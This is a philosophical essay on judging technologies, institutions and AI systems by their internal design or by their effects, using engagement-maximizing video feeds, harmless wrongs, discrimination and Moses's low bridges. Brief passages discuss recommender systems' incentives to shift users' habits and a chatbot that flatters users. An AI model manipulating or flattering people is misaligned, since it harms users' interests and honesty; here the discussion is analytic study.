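# Judging Objectionable Systems by Their Internal Structure or by Their Outcomes

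## The question and the terms it needs

Some objections to technologies, institutions and AI systems concern their internal structure, which includes their design, rules, aims and the reasoning behind their decisions. Others concern their effects on people's lives. The same system often attracts both, since harmful systems tend to have structural flaws. But either objection can apply without the other. Many people would object to a police file on an innocent citizen even if no officer ever opened it and it changed nothing in that citizen's life. A drug that careful chemists designed well and tested honestly may still injure thousands.

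Moral philosophers have long argued over this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that moral properties such as rightness depend only on consequences. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong only because of its effects on other people. Opponents hold that the nature of an act, or what happened before it, can matter in its own right. Legal scholars of technology have a parallel disagreement. *Beyond Instrumentalism* (Pasquale and Cockfield, 2018) contrasts instrumentalists, who treat technology as a neutral tool for its users' purposes, with substantivists, who look to its nature rather than its results. The parallel is loose, because substantivists also worry that technologies change what people value, which is itself a result, though a slow one that is hard to measure.

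### A feed that maximizes time spent

An app that shows short videos might start each one automatically when the last ends (autoplay), let users scroll without reaching an end (endless scrolling), and rank the videos to keep people watching as long as possible. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a similar app, one of China's largest short-video platforms. Its software selects several million candidates from a pool of billions of videos. It evaluates these using the features of each video, context such as location and time of day, and the user's "embedding", a long list of numbers that represents the user's tastes as inferred from past viewing. It then sends the 10 to 20 highest-ranked videos to the user's phone. The platform's revenue depends heavily on how much people use the app, so total engagement is its central business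 metric.

Two critics might judge such a feed differently. One objects to what the company built it to do. She finds a system designed to get as many hours as possible out of a person objectionable before anyone has opened it. The other accepts the ranking rule itself and would object only if someone showed him users who sleep worse, feel worse, or cannot stop when they want to.

Real critics seldom judge by structure or outcomes alone. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, calls the design that many leading platforms share "inherently toxic", which sounds like a judgement of structure. Yet she supports it with evidence of harm, citing Amnesty International's research on how TikTok's feed can draw children who watch mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for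 technology, sounds more concerned with outcomes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes her as saying that the EU's Digital Services Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their ...". But she was responding to a finding about two design features, scrolling and autoplay. The same dispute has reached American courts, where a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features in March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026).

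### Inside, outside and in between

This report uses three terms to keep the two complaints separate. A *system* is the thing being judged, whether a technology, an institution or an AI model. An *internal feature* is a fact about how a system is built or works that one can state without saying what happened to anyone afterwards, for example that autoplay is on by default. A *downstream outcome* is a later state of people or the world that the system helped to cause, for example that teenagers are on the app at two in the morning.

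The phrase "addictive design" describes a design by its supposed effect, so anyone who uses it has already asserted an outcome. This also matters in law. As Julian Morgan points out in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Digital Services Act does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. It requires very large platforms to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks to wellbeing, and the Commission has to argue that this duty justifies making a company switch off a particular feature.

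Between the plain inside and the plain outside lie design, intent, process and behaviour, roughly in that order.

Design is the easiest to place. It includes the autoplay setting, the ranking objective and less visible facts such as the incentives a training set-up creates. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, show how to identify these incentives by drawing the set-up as a diagram, with arrows from the system's choices to whatever they affect, and from there to the reward. If a path runs from the choices to the reward through a variable, the system has an incentive to control that variable. Suppose engineers reward a feed for total watch time over many sessions. One path then runs through the user's future state, because a person whose habits have shifted towards the app will watch more later. If they reward the feed only for the next video,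 that path disappears from the diagram, although Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining might bring back the pressure to shift users' habits. Such an incentive is an internal feature because it exists even if the system never acts on it, and a system with too little data or training may not act on it.

Intent is harder to place, partly because it is unclear whose intent is in question. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several candidates: the intention of the designers, the product or service, or the user, or the foreseeable effect of the AI. The designers' intention is a fact about the system's origin that internal documents might reveal. Foreseeable effect is closer to the outcome end, since it imputes intent by reasoning backwards from outcomes. Carroll and colleagues offer another definition, which concerns only the software. They say a system intends a behaviour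 if it can be understood as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective, but they add that there is no agreed way to measure this.

Process means the steps a system takes to reach a result, and two different processes can produce the same result. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening for shared values and the other by making threats. Similarly, average viewing time could not distinguish two feeds that both hold people for an average of fifty minutes, one by finding videos they are glad to have seen and the other by starting them on long series they feel they have put too much time into to abandon.

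Cherep and colleagues define behaviour as the patterns of action that arise between an agent and its environment. Of the terms here, it is the furthest from the system's internals, and whether it counts as part of the system or as an outcome depends on who is studying it. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. A researcher who studies the model's internal computations would call the flattery an outcome of those computations. A sociologist who wants to know whether a million flattered users make worse decisions would call the flattery a feature of the system and the decisions the outcome. Neither is confused, but they could argue for a long time about "judging AI by its outcomes" before noticing that they have drawn the system's boundary in different places.

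### What makes a feed objectionable, and what shows it

People often confuse the question of what makes a system objectionable with the question of how anyone can find out that it is. A *ground* answers the first question. A *sign* helps answer only the second, because it raises the probability that a system is objectionable without making it so. For example, a cracked girder is a sign that a bridge is dangerous. The bridge is objectionable because it may fall on people, and the same crack would be unobjectionable in a sculpture, where it puts no one at risk.

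A feature can cause harm and still be only a sign. If autoplay keeps children awake, someone who cares only about the children will want it removed, but that person objects only to the lost sleep.

Consequentialists have long relied on a related distinction. Critics complained that nobody could calculate all the consequences of every act. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, is that consequences are the criterion of right action but calculating them need not be the method of choosing. Similarly, total return makes a stock a good investment, but the best way to choose may be to buy an index fund. A regulator could hold that only users' welfare matters in assessing a video feed and still spend her days reading ranking code. She would be using outcomes as her criterion and internal features as her method, which is consistent.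 She may also have good practical reasons for this, since she can read the code before launch, when no harm has yet occurred.

The same words can therefore be used to make different claims. In *Position*, Cherep and colleagues urge researchers to study the processes behind an AI agent's results because those processes are often the most reliable guide to what a system will do in new conditions. They expressly separate this from the moral question of whether ends justify means. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising. A perfect record of outputs could answer the worry about prediction in *Position*, but it would not show that a system is intelligent in this sense.

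To find out which kind of claim a critic is making, we can ask her to suppose that the feed has not harmed its users and was never likely to. If she drops her objection, she was treating the feature as a sign of harm; if she still objects, she was treating it as a ground for objection. The words "never likely to" are necessary because some consequentialists judge by foreseeable or probable consequences rather than actual ones. They can condemn a risky feed that by luck hurt nobody, and they are still objecting to outcomes.

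The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism, by listing whatever the theory objects to among the bad consequences. This is an objection to distinguishing structure from outcomes at all. If "having spent an evening on a system designed to take up people's evenings" counts as an outcome, then the first critic cares about outcomes too, and the two critics have nothing left to dispute. The definition above avoids this by requiring an outcome to be a later state of people or the world. Poor sleep is such a state, and one can describe it without mentioning how the ranking works. This definition is a choice about words, but without it the two critics could not state their disagreement.

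A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Users seldom tell platforms what they value, so watch time has become the standard proxy for interest. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes watch time as confounded by factors unrelated to preference, and tries to correct it by comparing each viewing with other people's viewings of the same video and with the same person's viewings of other videos. YouTube moved from counting clicks to counting watch time around 2011 and 2012. One explanation is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. *Agentic AI* (2026) calls it unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction any better than clicks, or favours videos that grip people but that they do not value afterwards.

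The same hours can also be evidence of compulsion. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) treats minors' night-time use of the app and how often people open it as indicators of compulsive use. An engineer may therefore read a long session as interest where a regulator reads compulsion, and the session's length alone doesn't show whether the user wanted to stay. A proxy may also stop tracking its target once people or machines optimize it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) gives some idea of how far engagement can diverge from other goods. It reports that 13 recommender systems performed competitively on engagement, while the depth of the videos they recommended was close to that of a random selection. However, depth is the paper's own score for how deeply a video conveys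 information, and a low score is no loss to a viewer who wants light entertainment.

### Four positions

Separate answers to the two questions give four positions worth distinguishing.

| Position | What makes a system objectionable | What counts as evidence | What it would take to condemn the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Outcomes | Outcomes | Harm measured in users, and proof that the feed caused it |
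| Outcomes, read from features | Outcomes | Outcomes and features | A feature that reliably goes with harm, present in this feed |
| Features in themselves | Certain features | Features | The feature, and an argument that it is objectionable whatever follows |
| Both, weighed | Features and outcomes | Features and outcomes | Objectionable features and harms that together outweigh the benefits |

Judging a system only by its outcomes is the simplest approach, but it makes harm hard to prove. Users must be worse off than they would otherwise have been, not just unhappy, and it is unclear what to compare them with. Carroll and colleagues list the options: the same app with random or reverse-chronological videos, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. A person who scrolls for two hours might otherwise have slept or watched television. It is also unclear what counts as harm. *Manipulation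 and the AI Act* counts staying on a platform when one does not want to as a form of harm, even though the immediate loss may be as small as a missed chance to do the laundry. And since the evidence consists of people already harmed, a new feed cannot be judged until it has had time to cause harm.

Inferring outcomes from features is quicker than measuring them, but the inference is only as reliable as the link between the two. Suppose that a fifth of all feeds harm their users, and that 80% of the harmful feeds and 60% of the harmless ones have autoplay. Out of a hundred feeds, 64 have autoplay and 16 of those are harmful, so finding autoplay raises the probability of harm from 20% to 25%. This is weak evidence, and hardly enough to condemn a feed. A feature has to be much more common among harmful feeds than among harmless ones to justify that judgment.

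The Commission's cases fit this position best. The Commission charges TikTok with failing to assess adequately how certain features could harm users' wellbeing, and cites research suggesting they may lead to compulsive behaviour. The remedies, however, concern the features themselves. Those in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) include turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommender less focused on engagement. Both findings are preliminary, and TikTok calls the one against it "categorically false".

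A critic who objects to features in themselves needs no data about users, but she does need an argument that doesn't also cover systems she accepts. If she objects that the feed has an incentive to change people, her objection also applies to software that puts mathematics exercises in the order that teaches best, which Carroll and colleagues point out would be useless without such an incentive. She will have to say how the feed differs from the tutoring software. Perhaps its influence is hidden, or nobody agreed to it, or it targets the user's time rather than anything the user is trying to achieve. She may add that treatment can wrong people without leaving them worse off, as Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark hold of some algorithms in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024).

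Weighing both structure and outcomes is probably closest to how most people think. On this view, something is wrong with a machine built to hold people's attention, but a feed that does this might still be worth having if it cheers up many lonely users. The difficulty is deciding how much benefit would excuse the feed's ranking rule. Someone who cannot say so in advance can reach whichever verdict she likes after seeing the figures.

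## Whether something can be wrong without doing harm

Anyone who objects to a feature in itself has to explain how a system can be objectionable when it has made nobody's life worse. The usual explanation is that harming people differs from wronging them. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to an interest. A person has an interest in anything whose condition makes her better or worse off, such as her health or a tolerable environment. He defined wronging a person as treating her in an unjust and morally indefensible way.

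Harm and wrong usually go together, but someone who injures an attacker in self-defence harms him without wronging him. Feinberg also distinguished harm from mere unpleasantness. A foul smell that a passer-by can walk away from is an offence, and it becomes a harm only if it interferes with some interest. Feinberg thought wrongs without harm were unusual, and Diberardino and colleagues quote his remark about "rare nonharmful wrongs and common nonwrongful harms". The case for objecting to a system's features in themselves depends on whether wrongs without harm exist.

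### Harm as a comparison

To say that an event set someone back, one has to say what it set her back from. The dominant answer is the counterfactual account, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not happened. If W stands for how well her life goes, then

harm of an event = W without the event − W with the event

and a negative result is a benefit. A controlled experiment estimates the same difference, averaged over many people, so the account suits anyone who hopes to settle disputes about a system by measurement.

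Measuring harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise gives odd results when one cause acts before another can. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. Suppose a teenager has two video apps, A and B, and would sleep eight hours if she had neither. She opens A and sleeps five hours. Without A, she would have opened B and slept four and a half. By this test, A has benefited her by half an hour, although it kept her up for three. If B would also have kept her up for exactly three hours, the harm from A is zero. On nights when she opens B first, the harm from B is zero too. Each company could then truthfully report that its app had done no harm by this test, although she lost three hours of sleep every night to one app or the other.

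Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, reports that the difficulty has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the notion of harm. Immerman's own repair, as its name suggests, compares an act with the agent's having done nothing. That comparison would not show that the teenager was harmed, because B was waiting whatever A's makers did. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that the repair also fails when an agent does several things at once. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes instead that only some alternatives to an act matter to whether it harmed anyone. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh makes a more general objection: in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better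 off otherwise nor true that the victim would not have been.

These difficulties affect the search for harmless wrongs. If an act seems harmless only because something as bad or worse was about to happen to the victim anyway, the test for harm may be wrong. A convincing example therefore needs a victim who was not about to suffer such a misfortune.

### A stranger in the bed

The argument for treating features as grounds of objection has three steps:

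1. Some treatment wrongs people without leaving them worse off.
2. What makes such treatment wrong is a fact about the treatment.
3. So some objections need no measured harm.

The second step covers consent as well as the physical details of an act. Whether the person agreed is also a fact about how they were treated, and it holds before any effects appear. Most of the dispute concerns the first step.

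The best-known example of a harmless wrong comes from Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), and Spena's *Harmless Rapes?* (2010) quotes it in full. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock and naps in your bed. He puts his own sheets over yours, wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and is too light to wear out the mattress. Nothing worse was about to happen to the house, so the pre-emption problem does not arise. Most people would still say that he had no right to be there.

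Ripstein uses the case against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with a "sovereignty principle", which permits only those restrictions that secure people's independence from one another. On this view the stranger wrongs the owner because she had the right to decide who sleeps there. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) notes that defenders of the harm principle often appeal to personal sovereignty to settle how their principle applies, so critics can ask why they also need the idea of harm. Tadros (2011) concludes that the criminal law needs both ideas. He argues that if sovereignty were the only basis for restricting conduct, the reason for protecting people from harm would depend on their being sovereign, and some people, presumably including infants, lack the capacity for that.

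Naps like this would do no harm even if they were common. A thousand cupfuls of solvent can poison a river because each does a little damage, but each nap does none. Ripstein adds that the nap is just as objectionable if one person does it as if many do. The legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute make a subtler appeal to harm, which Spena discusses. They argue that a law against harmless wrongs can still prevent harm, since people would live in fear if such acts were permitted. That may justify a prohibition, but it does not explain why this owner, rather than the public in general, has the complaint.

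The judgment that the nap is wrong is more secure than any theory of why it is wrong. Healey describes the philosopher Owens's view that harmless trespass is wrong only where a convention of property rights exists. Owens holds that such conventions serve a special interest people have in being able to give or refuse permission, which does not reduce to an interest in pleasure, knowledge or control over one's life. Healey doubts that simply assuming that this interest exists can explain why anything is wrong.

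### Watching someone who never finds out

Suppose a landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom and watches her for a year. He records nothing, tells nobody, and removes the camera before he dies. Her life goes exactly as it would have gone otherwise.

Gardner and Shute's argument about a much graver wrong applies here. They consider the rape of an unconscious victim who never learns of it and whose life afterwards is unchanged. They argue that victims feel violated because someone has violated them, and that the feeling would be irrational if nothing else were wrong. They therefore reject the view, held by some people, that rape is wrong because of the terrible experience it causes. Similarly, a tenant who found the camera would be distressed at having been watched. If only that distress made the landlord's conduct wrong, he would have done nothing wrong had he hidden the camera well enough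 that the tenant never found it.

A defender of the harm-based view can answer that the landlord did harm the tenant. She has an interest in privacy, and on Feinberg's definition he set it back whether or not she noticed. Spena similarly argues that, on a better understanding of "harm", no rape is ever harmless. This answer has some merit, because some harms do seem to leave a person's experience untouched, as when someone secretly ruins another's life's work. But an observer could later find the ruined work, while in the landlord's case there is nothing to find except that he watched. Someone who calls this a harm rejects the first step of the argument as worded, since the tenant is now worse off in one respect. The conclusion still follows, because no examination of her later life would reveal the harm.

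### Discrimination that benefits its target

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal* contains the most developed harm-based account of a particular wrong, discrimination. He holds that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative situation without it. In *Harmless Discrimination*, Slavny and Parr (2016) argue that this account misses some wrongful discrimination and does not fully explain why the rest is wrong.

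They begin with one of Lippert-Rasmussen's own examples. In the 1930s the head of a German university discriminates against a Jewish lecturer over promotion. The lecturer has to emigrate to the United States, where he ends up much better off. The harm-based account seems to imply that the head did nothing wrong, but its defenders have several replies. The head had every reason to expect a bad result, and perhaps wrongness depends on what an agent expects. His act also contributed to a system of persecution that harmed many others. Finally, the account may be using the wrong comparison. The lecturer would probably have suffered further persecution had he stayed, so one could instead compare his actual life with one in which nobody discriminated against him afterwards. This last reply treats the case as one of pre-emption, which seems right.

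Slavny and Parr therefore construct a case that none of these replies fits. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, rejects applicants with dark skin because she does not want to be near them. She has read Lippert-Rasmussen and wants to harm nobody, so she uses her connections to get each of them an additional place at Oxford, which they like equally well. She hides this so well that people take her for a champion of racial equality. A critic could still say that each applicant loses a place at Cambridge and is compensated for it. In a further version, Helen rejects no one but gives these applicants the extra option of Oxford, which they prefer, hoping they will take it. Slavny and Parr maintain that she still wrongs them, although they only gain from what she does.

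One might argue that this is a harm after all, to the applicants' dignity or equal standing. Slavny and Parr object that if every offensive motive counts as a harm, the harm-based account absorbs its rivals' claims and no longer competes with them. A different defence is that Helen has a bad character but does nothing impermissible. Slavny and Parr answer with the case of a woman whose family will be killed unless she robs a post office. She has an excellent reason to do it, but she does it for the thrill, and in their view that makes the robbery wrong. A philosopher who thinks motives never affect what a person may do can reply that the robbery was permissible too, and that the robber, like Helen, is merely a worse person for her motive.

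Richard Arneson argues that bad motives are not enough to make an act wrong. Someone who angrily sticks pins in a Justin Bieber doll, knowing that this can hurt nobody, acts from hostility but surely does no wrong. Parr, in *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, agrees about the doll and adds that a bad intention can make discrimination wrong only if there is some probability that the act will affect its target. The effect need not be harmful. In his example, a law firm's hiring committee does not want a Hispanic colleague, so its members arrange for Marta to get a better-paid job at the firm she likes best. Parr thinks they wrong her, although she is grateful for their help. His condition also implies that a racist screening rule on a programmer's laptop would wrong no one if no employer will ever use it and nobody expects anyone to.

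Those who reject the harm-based account disagree about what should replace it. Larry Alexander locates the wrong in the discriminator's intention when it denies the victim's equal moral status. Gardner, in *Discrimination*, also looks to the discriminator's reasons, but holds that society and the law choose which reasons to exclude. Deborah Hellman argues that the act is wrong because it demeans someone by expressing that she is unworthy of equal concern, whatever the agent had in mind. T. M. Scanlon similarly asks whether the victim could reasonably find an offensive meaning in the act. Helen's case favours the accounts based on mental states, since her motive is clear but her secrecy means that others see nothing demeaning in her conduct. Software favours the accounts based on expression, because a rule that ranks people by race might demean them even if its designers had never thought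 about it. A program has no prejudices of its own, so on an account based on mental states, the prejudice would have to be in its designers or users.

### Wrongs by algorithm

Diberardino and colleagues apply Feinberg's distinction between harm and wrong to automated decisions. They complain that most writing about "algorithmic harm" either never defines harm or defines it as a wrongful setback, which merges the two ideas. Such writing then overlooks wrongs that do no harm and harms that are not wrongful.

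A system can harm people without wronging them. An automated system that justifiably selects an employee for redundancy may do her serious harm. Software that calculates radiation doses for cancer patients damages their bodies to treat them, and a screening program that follows the best clinical evidence will still give some patients false results. People harmed in these ways may need help, but that does not mean anyone owes them reparation.

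In the other, a system wrongs people without harming them. A qualified job seeker applies to two companies. One company's algorithm rejects her because she belongs to a protected class, and the other company offers her a job, which she gladly takes. She disliked the first company and would have turned it down anyway, but the authors say that it still wronged her. A harm theorist could point to the option she lost, as with Helen's applicants, but losing an option she would never have used is minor compared with being discriminated against. The authors' second example is more doubtful. A hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were, and so assigned too little extra care to Black patients. The authors hold that it also wronged the white patients, although they benefited, because it treated them unjustly too. It is not obvious what complaint those patients would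 have on their own behalf.

The paper says designers should avoid wrongful harms first and foreseeable systematic harms second, and should not build a system if they can reasonably expect it to wrong someone. Since the paper defines a wrong as morally indefensible treatment, that last rule follows almost from the definition. Recognising a wrong in advance is the difficult part, and the paper sets two requirements for doing so.

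Objections to a system's internal structure first require people to understand harms and wrongs in their social context. A lending model that uses postcodes may look neutral until one knows that racial oppression helped to determine who lives where. This makes it harder to object to a feature just by pointing at it, because the same line of code could be innocent in a country with a different history. The objection is still not about outcomes, because that history exists before the model makes its first decision.

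The other requirement is to consult a wide range of affected people and communities. The paper's example is the vaccine passport. A designer who has never had reason to distrust doctors may not foresee that people from groups with a long history of medical mistreatment will decline vaccination and then be shut out of public places. Consultation should uncover many such problems. It is less useful for finding concealed wrongs, because Marta would have praised the law firm if anyone had consulted her about it.

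### Counting the wrong as part of the outcome

A consequentialist can answer all these examples by counting the wrong itself as a bad consequence. The nap then has a bad result, the trespass, so the consequentialist needs no special category of harmless wrongs.

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, provides terms for assessing this move. An act's narrow outcome is its downstream effects, while its broad outcome also includes the act itself. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing him clearly has the better narrow outcome, since one person dies instead of five. Philosophers who "consequentialize" accept the common judgment that pushing is wrong and explain it through the broad outcome. They say a killing is bad in itself, so one death plus a killing is worse than five deaths. Similarly, the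 broad outcome of the nap is an undamaged house plus a trespass.

Muñoz argues that this removes the reason for being a consequentialist. He says people are attracted to the theory by the thought that it can never be wrong to bring about the best outcome, which is attractive only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. Someone who says that a killing is bad apart from the deaths has given up that view of action. Douglas Portmore, one of the philosophers Muñoz criticises, can reply that an act is among the things it produces, as when a person runs simply to make it the case that she runs. But if acts count among their own products, the principle that bringing about the best outcome is never wrong rules out very little, because anyone who objects to an act for any reason can say that the act made its own outcome worse.

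This move mostly changes the names of the positions in the dispute. A consequentialist who counts only the nap's later effects sees nothing wrong with it, while one who also counts the trespass objects to it, as Ripstein does. The two still disagree for the same reason as before.

The one real difference is that if trespasses are simply bad things to have in the world, it should be right to break into one house whenever doing so would prevent five other break-ins, and people who believe in the owner's rights would deny that. To agree with them, the consequentialist has to say that a trespass is especially bad from the trespasser's own point of view. If she would otherwise commit the five other break-ins herself later, he has to add that her present trespass is especially bad from her present point of view. With enough adjustments of this kind he reaches the same verdicts as the believer in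 rights, but in both theories the trespass is then wrong because the owner refused permission.

The third step of the argument also holds on the broad view. Researchers could compare the owners of a thousand houses where strangers had napped with a thousand similar owners whose houses had stood empty, and find no difference in sleep, income, mood or mattress wear. On the broad view, each outcome in the first group would still be worse because it included a trespass. To show this, the researchers would need evidence about how the strangers came to be in the houses and whether the owners had agreed.

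## Whether a design or an institution can be objectionable in itself

A bridge, a voting system or a video feed differs from a single act, such as a trespass, in that it lasts for years and most of the people who use it or live under it had no part in making it. Anyone who objects to such a system in itself has to find something bad in it besides its makers' motives, its users' acts and its effects on everyone else.

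### Winner and the low bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people can settle a dispute in their community by designing a device or structure in a particular way. He also argued that some technologies require a particular form of authority, or at least suit it much better than they suit others.

Winner's best-known example of a design that settles a dispute is a set of some 200 low overpasses on Long Island. They were built by Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses chose their height to keep buses off his parkways, and so to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, away from the beaches.

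Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced this story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and knows of no earlier source. Caro based it on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who, decades after the event, measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the motive. Joerges also points out that American parkways generally barred buses and other commercial vehicles, apparently with one exception, so Moses could hardly have admitted them, and that people could reach the beaches by other routes. City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson, who attributes the bridges' height to cost. It also mentions a 1937 bus timetable with daily services from Flushing to Jones Beach.

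Some evidence counts against Moses. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, the historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found Moses's substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, or about nine feet. Other parkway builders presumably also cared about cost and appearance, so these concerns do not obviously explain the difference. The bus ban does not rule out a hostile motive either, since officials can repeal a ban far more easily than they can raise a bridge. Moses's motive remains uncertain, but there is little evidence that the bridges themselves kept many people from reaching the sea.

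Even if Moses had lowered a bridge out of racism, while the ban lasted the bridge would have excluded only people whom the ban already excluded. Anyone who still objects to the bridge must be objecting to its purpose. For someone concerned about the exclusion, Moses's veto of a railway branch to Jones Beach and the 80-cent one-way fare are better targets. Moses wrote in 1951 that the fare was driving low-income families to crowded Coney Island instead.

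The effect is clearer in Winner's second example. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick's factory in Chicago installed moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost than skilled workers had. The company used the machines to break the moulders' union, and abandoned them after three years. The machines had both a hostile purpose and a harmful effect, so the example cannot show which of the two makes a design objectionable.

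Winner thought that any state with an atomic bomb needs a rigid, secretive chain of command to control it. As Joerges explains, Winner distinguished technologies that strictly require certain social relations from those that are merely very compatible with them. He also distinguished relations inside a technology's workings from those outside. Nuclear power is his example of a technology that strictly requires certain internal relations. If he is right, people can foresee the authoritarian management before they build the plant. But they would then be objecting to the management, which the plant brings about, and the reactor design would be an unusually reliable sign of it.

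### Whether an artifact can embody values

The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that artifacts contain values at all. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Artifacts embody values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. People cannot do so.
3. Therefore artifacts embody no values, or do so only in a trivial sense.

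Pitt challenges his opponents to find Moses's racism on the blueprint of an overpass. They can point to the height, but the blueprint also gives the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one number a value and not the other. He also asks whose values an artifact would embody. A university's president may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, while its players may see it as a step towards a professional career.

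Miller rejects both premises. Some designs, such as bars across a city bench that stop homeless people from sleeping on it, work because few people notice their purpose. An investigator can still identify the purpose, sometimes from design documents and sometimes from the object. Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's history of the bridges is true. If it is not, the bridges may fail this test, because a low bridge is cheaper. Autoplay probably fails it too, since someone cooking with messy hands has a good reason to want the next video to start by itself.

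Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's case against Pitt unconvincing but agrees that Pitt is wrong. Pitt describes the overpass as bricks, stones and measurements, but a purely physical description leaves out what makes it an overpass. Describing it as an artifact requires saying what it is for, and people can discover functions empirically, as biologists do. Heyndels also interprets the neutrality thesis as the claim that artifacts *cannot* embody values. A counterexample need only be possible to refute that claim, so the Moses story could refute it even if the story is false. The logic is good, but it does not show that any actual bridge or feed embodies values.

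To judge a particular artifact, one needs an account of what embodying a value involves. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes offered one in 2014. On their account, an artifact *x* embodies a value *V* if its designed properties have the potential to achieve *V* or contribute to it, under appropriate circumstances, because its designers designed it for *V*. There are three conditions:

- The designers designed *x* for *V*.
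- Using *x* is conducive to *V*.
- Using *x* is conducive to *V* because they designed it for *V*.

A sea dike meets all three conditions for embodying safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody wellbeing, whatever its makers intended, because it fails to help the patient.

Suppose a company designs a video feed to maximize viewing time, and people watch longer as a result. The feed meets the three conditions for embodying viewing time, though few people besides the company would call that a value. Compulsion is a harder case because it depends on what the designers intended. The feed embodies compulsion if they wanted users to find it hard to stop and the design has that effect, but not if they wanted only to entertain people, even if millions of users cannot stop. A defender of the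 account can add that once designers know about a systematic bad effect, they have a duty to redesign the feed, and that until they do, it fails to embody respect for its users. This criticism is serious, but it applies only after someone has noticed the effect.

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that an account based on designers' intentions makes an artifact's values hard to know and does not allow them to change. Klenk instead bases the values on affordances, the actions an artifact makes more likely in given circumstances. For example, autoplay makes people more likely to watch another video, and a researcher can check this without reading the company's emails. But a bread knife also makes stabbings slightly more likely. Without intentions, the account needs another way to avoid implying that nearly every object embodies many bad values.

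On both accounts, an artifact's values depend partly on what it tends to cause. A tendency is an internal feature. For example, a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. But fragility is a defect only because broken glasses are a nuisance, and a tendency towards compulsion similarly seems bad because compulsion is bad. Pitt is probably wrong that artifacts must be neutral, but his critics have not shown that an artifact can be objectionable apart from both its effects and its designers' aims.

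### A master who never interferes

Institutions are a better case, because they consist partly of rules about who may do what to whom. Philip Pettit asks us to imagine a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, so if freedom were just the absence of interference, he would be free. Pettit thinks this is absurd and concludes that freedom is the absence of domination, which means not living under a power that someone else can exercise over you as he pleases. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) treats the slave as the extreme case of a person without legally secured independence, however much latitude the master gives him. People who are not slaves can also be dominated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roman republicans distinguished domination by the state from domination by private parties.

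The master's power is an internal feature of slavery. Anyone can read it in the law without knowing how a single master behaved.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, among others, defend the view that Pettit rejects. They reply that the slave is unfree because his master may well interfere, and that the degree of his unfreedom depends on how likely this is. A 1% chance of serious interference each year, for example, comes to about 26% over thirty years, and the master may also die and leave the slave to a crueller heir. The slave also has to keep his master's favour. He may be free to speak his mind and free to travel, but not free to do both if his master would respond to frankness by refusing to let him leave. The risk of interference can therefore explain much of what troubles people about the kindly master.

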